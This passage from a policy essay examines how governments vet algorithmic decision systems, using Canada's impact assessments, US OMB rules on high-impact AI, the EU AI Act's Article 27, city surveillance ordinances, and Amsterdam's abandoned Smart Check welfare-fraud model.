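Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment, transportation and veterans' agencies and the national police among the departments that have assessed their systems. Publishing the assessments can also help the people affected. A version of the report republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads the assessments to understand how software influences decisions about his clients, including whether they can work or must separate from their families.

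No good public evidence shows that an assessment has ever led a department to abandon or substantially change a system. No one seems to have compared the published assessments with all the systems that need one, so the compliance rate is unknown. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review and the timing of the assessment's release among the directive's challenges. Timing matters because an assessment published just before launch gives outsiders almost no chance to object.

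### The US rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set more demanding rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. A system can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision.

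An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment covers the expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the likely effects on civil rights, and the costs. An employee who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also train the operators, monitor the results and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. It must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

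This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but the memo doesn't require agencies to test whether staff make better decisions with the system. Everyone who judges the evidence also works for the agency. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if that officer approves them. Agencies must give the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate," but hearings and formal comment periods are only suggestions. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in practice agencies generally don't consult the public and seldom describe a system in more than a paragraph.

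Much depends on whether the agency classifies a system as high-impact. OMB presumes that certain uses are, including bail risk assessments, fraud detection in government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can still rule out a particular system on the grounds that its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party copy of the government's 2025 inventory, lists 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out.

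The phrase "principal basis" may create a loophole much like the one "solely" creates in European law. In August 2026, the federal Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could make the same argument about almost any score that an official reads before deciding.

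### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or shut down their high-impact systems. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. The deadline seems to have had some effect.

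Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft AI assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Some of these changes may well have been right, since a general office assistant seldom decides anything about a member of the public. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the agency's inspector general wanted better classifications.

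Agencies rarely used waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system or calling it a pilot achieves much the same thing. Several of the departments with the most power over individuals were also late, including Justice and Homeland Security, which had posted no updates when FedScoop checked. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

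Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that its border agency had downgraded an identity-checking tool without explanation and erased the information about its safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also removed the entries on that tool's safeguards, which had all read "in-progress."

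ICE did retire its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people living in the community during their immigration cases from one to five, with higher scores for those considered more likely to abscond. Green's proposal is meant to screen out this kind of tool, but ICE had used it for seven years, and why it was retired is unclear. A Brookings Institution researcher could only guess that it hadn't worked as ICE intended. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

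### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act, in the 2024 text, will require public bodies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The body must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

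The body does not have to wait for that authority's approval or hold a public hearing. It must describe its human oversight but can assume that the oversight works without having to show it, which is the kind of assumption Green objects to. The EU postponed this duty, along with the others for Annex III systems, until December 2, 2027, so there is no record yet of whether it stops bad algorithms.

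### City councils and surveillance technology

Some American city councils can refuse a technology outright, which makes them a better test of Green's second stage. His model is the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires the council to approve both a new surveillance technology and a policy for its use (Crockford, 2018, *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote*).

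Pandey and Saxena (2026) report in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that at least 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of such a law by 2021. The laws differ in strength. When New York's version was still a proposal, The Appeal noted that it would make the police report on their technologies but give the council no veto. A review in Lawfare found local surveillance laws promising but recommended that cities do more to stop vendors from using nondisclosure agreements to conceal their products.

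Nobody seems to have published a national count of how often councils reject proposals, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Suppose one council approves 19 of 20 proposals and another approves 10 of 20. The first council may approve whatever the police want, or its police may have learned to propose only what they can justify. The second council may be more careful, or its police may submit careless proposals. As with overrides, someone has to examine the individual decisions to know whether they were good.

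In February 2025 the Cambridge police sought approval for drones, license plate readers, and a device that gets data from locked phones. More than 40 people came to oppose them, according to *In Trump Era, Even Progressive Cambridge Picks Surveillance Over Civil Liberties* (2025), an article from BINJ, a Boston nonprofit newsroom. The council approved the plate readers and the phone device but sent the drones to a committee for further study. The Harvard Crimson reported that one resident warned that data from the plate readers would reach state and federal agencies.

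The council had approved the plate readers by six votes to three, and the city installed 16 of them over the summer. In October the council voted unanimously to switch them off because of concerns about how the vendor, Flock Safety, shared data nationwide (Boston 25 News' *Cambridge shuts off Flock Safety automatic license plate readers until further notice* gives both votes). In December the police commissioner revealed that Flock had installed two more cameras after the city ordered all the company's devices taken down. The city then ended the contract (Cambridge Day, 2025). In its *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025), the City of Cambridge said that events had substantiated the concerns about the company.

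The hearing partly worked, because residents raised the main objection before the council voted. The council approved the cameras anyway and reversed itself only after they were running. Shortly after the approval, the city's lawyers had said that councilors couldn't shut down a program they had approved. Crockford, whose organization had helped write the ordinance, replied that the drafters had explicitly intended councilors to have that power. Green's second stage focuses on the decision to adopt a system, but a law based on it should also state who can end the system's use.

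A council's vote isn't always final either. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's contract for Flock license plate readers, but the mayor overrode the vote, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. These cases are also imperfect evidence about risk scores. Plate readers collect information about everyone who drives past, so councilors mostly argued about privacy and data sharing. A council asked to approve a bail or welfare score would have to assess statistics on accuracy and bias, which is harder.

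### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam assessed the accuracy and bias of a welfare score it had built. The city tested the score on real applications and then dropped it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describe the project in unusual detail because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran analyses for them.

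When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with serious errors.

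The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, benefits history and number of addresses on file. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious substitutes for them, such as postal codes. They also chose a model whose workings people can inspect.

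The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism led the developers to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 the council told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council had no power to block the experiment, and the city continued.

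The developers then ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
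| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because they were more often flagged by mistake among those flagged. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. It also found that applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

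To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation and to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had been fine, and less weight to everyone else. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and the city's internal tests suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

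In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers normally did and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

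Lighthouse Reports suggests the cutoff was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could easily have raised the cutoff, but that wouldn't have explained why the bias reversed. The project's manager wanted about one more year to refine the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

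### Whether Amsterdam's tests worked

Amsterdam's tests worked, in that the city decided in advance what would count as success, measured it, and stopped when the model failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It suspended the model only after outside scrutiny.

But the corrected Smart Check passed tests on old applications before launch, then failed on new ones in a live pilot. Green's process, which doesn't include a live pilot, might have approved it. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, makes the general point that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A live pilot can reveal it, but only by exposing some people to a system that may treat them unfairly.

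The pilot also provides little evidence on whether reviewers catch a model's errors. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee would check each label, but the published results don't separate the errors employees corrected from those they missed. The two journalistic accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two directly.

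No elected body decided whether to test Smart Check on the public, either. City council members learned of the pilot in the month the city planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing the council instead of asking it. If the Participation Council could have refused, the project would have ended in 2022, and nobody would have faced an investigation because of the model.

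An early refusal would also have had a downside, because the city would probably not have discovered bias among its caseworkers. When it tested the model, it also tested them and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Yet the city went back to the caseworkers after the pilot, and it has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. The process stopped a bad algorithm but left a biased human procedure in place, as critics of Green's proposal would expect.

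### Reports and hearings as false reassurance

Smart Check's approvals and test results reassured the people running it. Its manager said the city could continue because the corrected model was fair, but that turned out to be wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said the city had used every recommended tool and still pursued "something that is fundamentally a bad idea." If the pilot's results had been slightly better, the city could have cited the same approvals to defend the model against his criticism.

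Green's worry about legitimation therefore also applies to his own remedy. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that opposes police surveillance, similarly objects that surveillance ordinances make surveillance look democratic without protecting the people under it.

Pandey and Saxena explain how this could happen with what they call the "legibility trap." Agencies decide in advance what their records of public participation will cover, such as the number of meetings or comments on privacy. Objections that fit these categories are recorded, but there is no category for a demand not to use the system at all. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted people, even though it has kept no usable account of their main complaint.

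Pandey and Saxena's example from Allegheny County is a document in which the county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about its screening tool. The participants named elsewhere in the records were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record that the families the tool would score had participated. In Detroit, residents did speak against facial recognition at council hearings, and one called it racially biased surveillance of Black residents. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool.

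Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents from three places chosen for their differences. They can show what official records omit, but not that the hearings made residents more willing to accept the technology or that officials would have decided differently with fuller records. The evidence that hearings legitimize bad systems is therefore about as weak as the evidence that human review does.

### A body that can refuse

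Supporters of the ordinances reply that the hearings matter because the body holding them has a veto. Under these laws, EFF argues, communities "can say 'no,' full stop," and often should. Green could add that his proposal also requires agencies to present evidence about results, so the people voting would have better information than the vendor's promises.

Pandey and Saxena partly agree. Of their three cases, they think Oakland came closest to giving residents real power, because the law allows the council to refuse a technology, a privacy commission outside the police department reviews each proposal first, the city has to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, and the police must report every year. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents it requested.

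A veto also helps only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. Cambridge's councilors could have refused the plate readers in February 2025, after hearing the objection that later persuaded them, and Detroit's council could have let its contract lapse. Detroit later passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. According to Pandey and Saxena, the law exempts emergencies, and the police decide what counts as one.

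Evidence can lead officials to end a system even where no outside body has a veto. Groot Wassink ended Smart Check after seeing the results, and he later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticized him for continuing. He expected to be held publicly accountable for the results, after a benefits scandal had brought down the national government. An American agency that reviews its own system, describes it in a sentence and can reclassify it without explanation faces much less pressure to act on a bad result.

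None of these governments has combined the two protections by giving results from a live pilot to an independent body that could refuse the system, so the strongest version of Green's reply is untested. That version also wouldn't satisfy the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which objects to police surveillance even when the technology works. Good results would make a council more likely to approve such a tool, and the residents under surveillance could still be outvoted.
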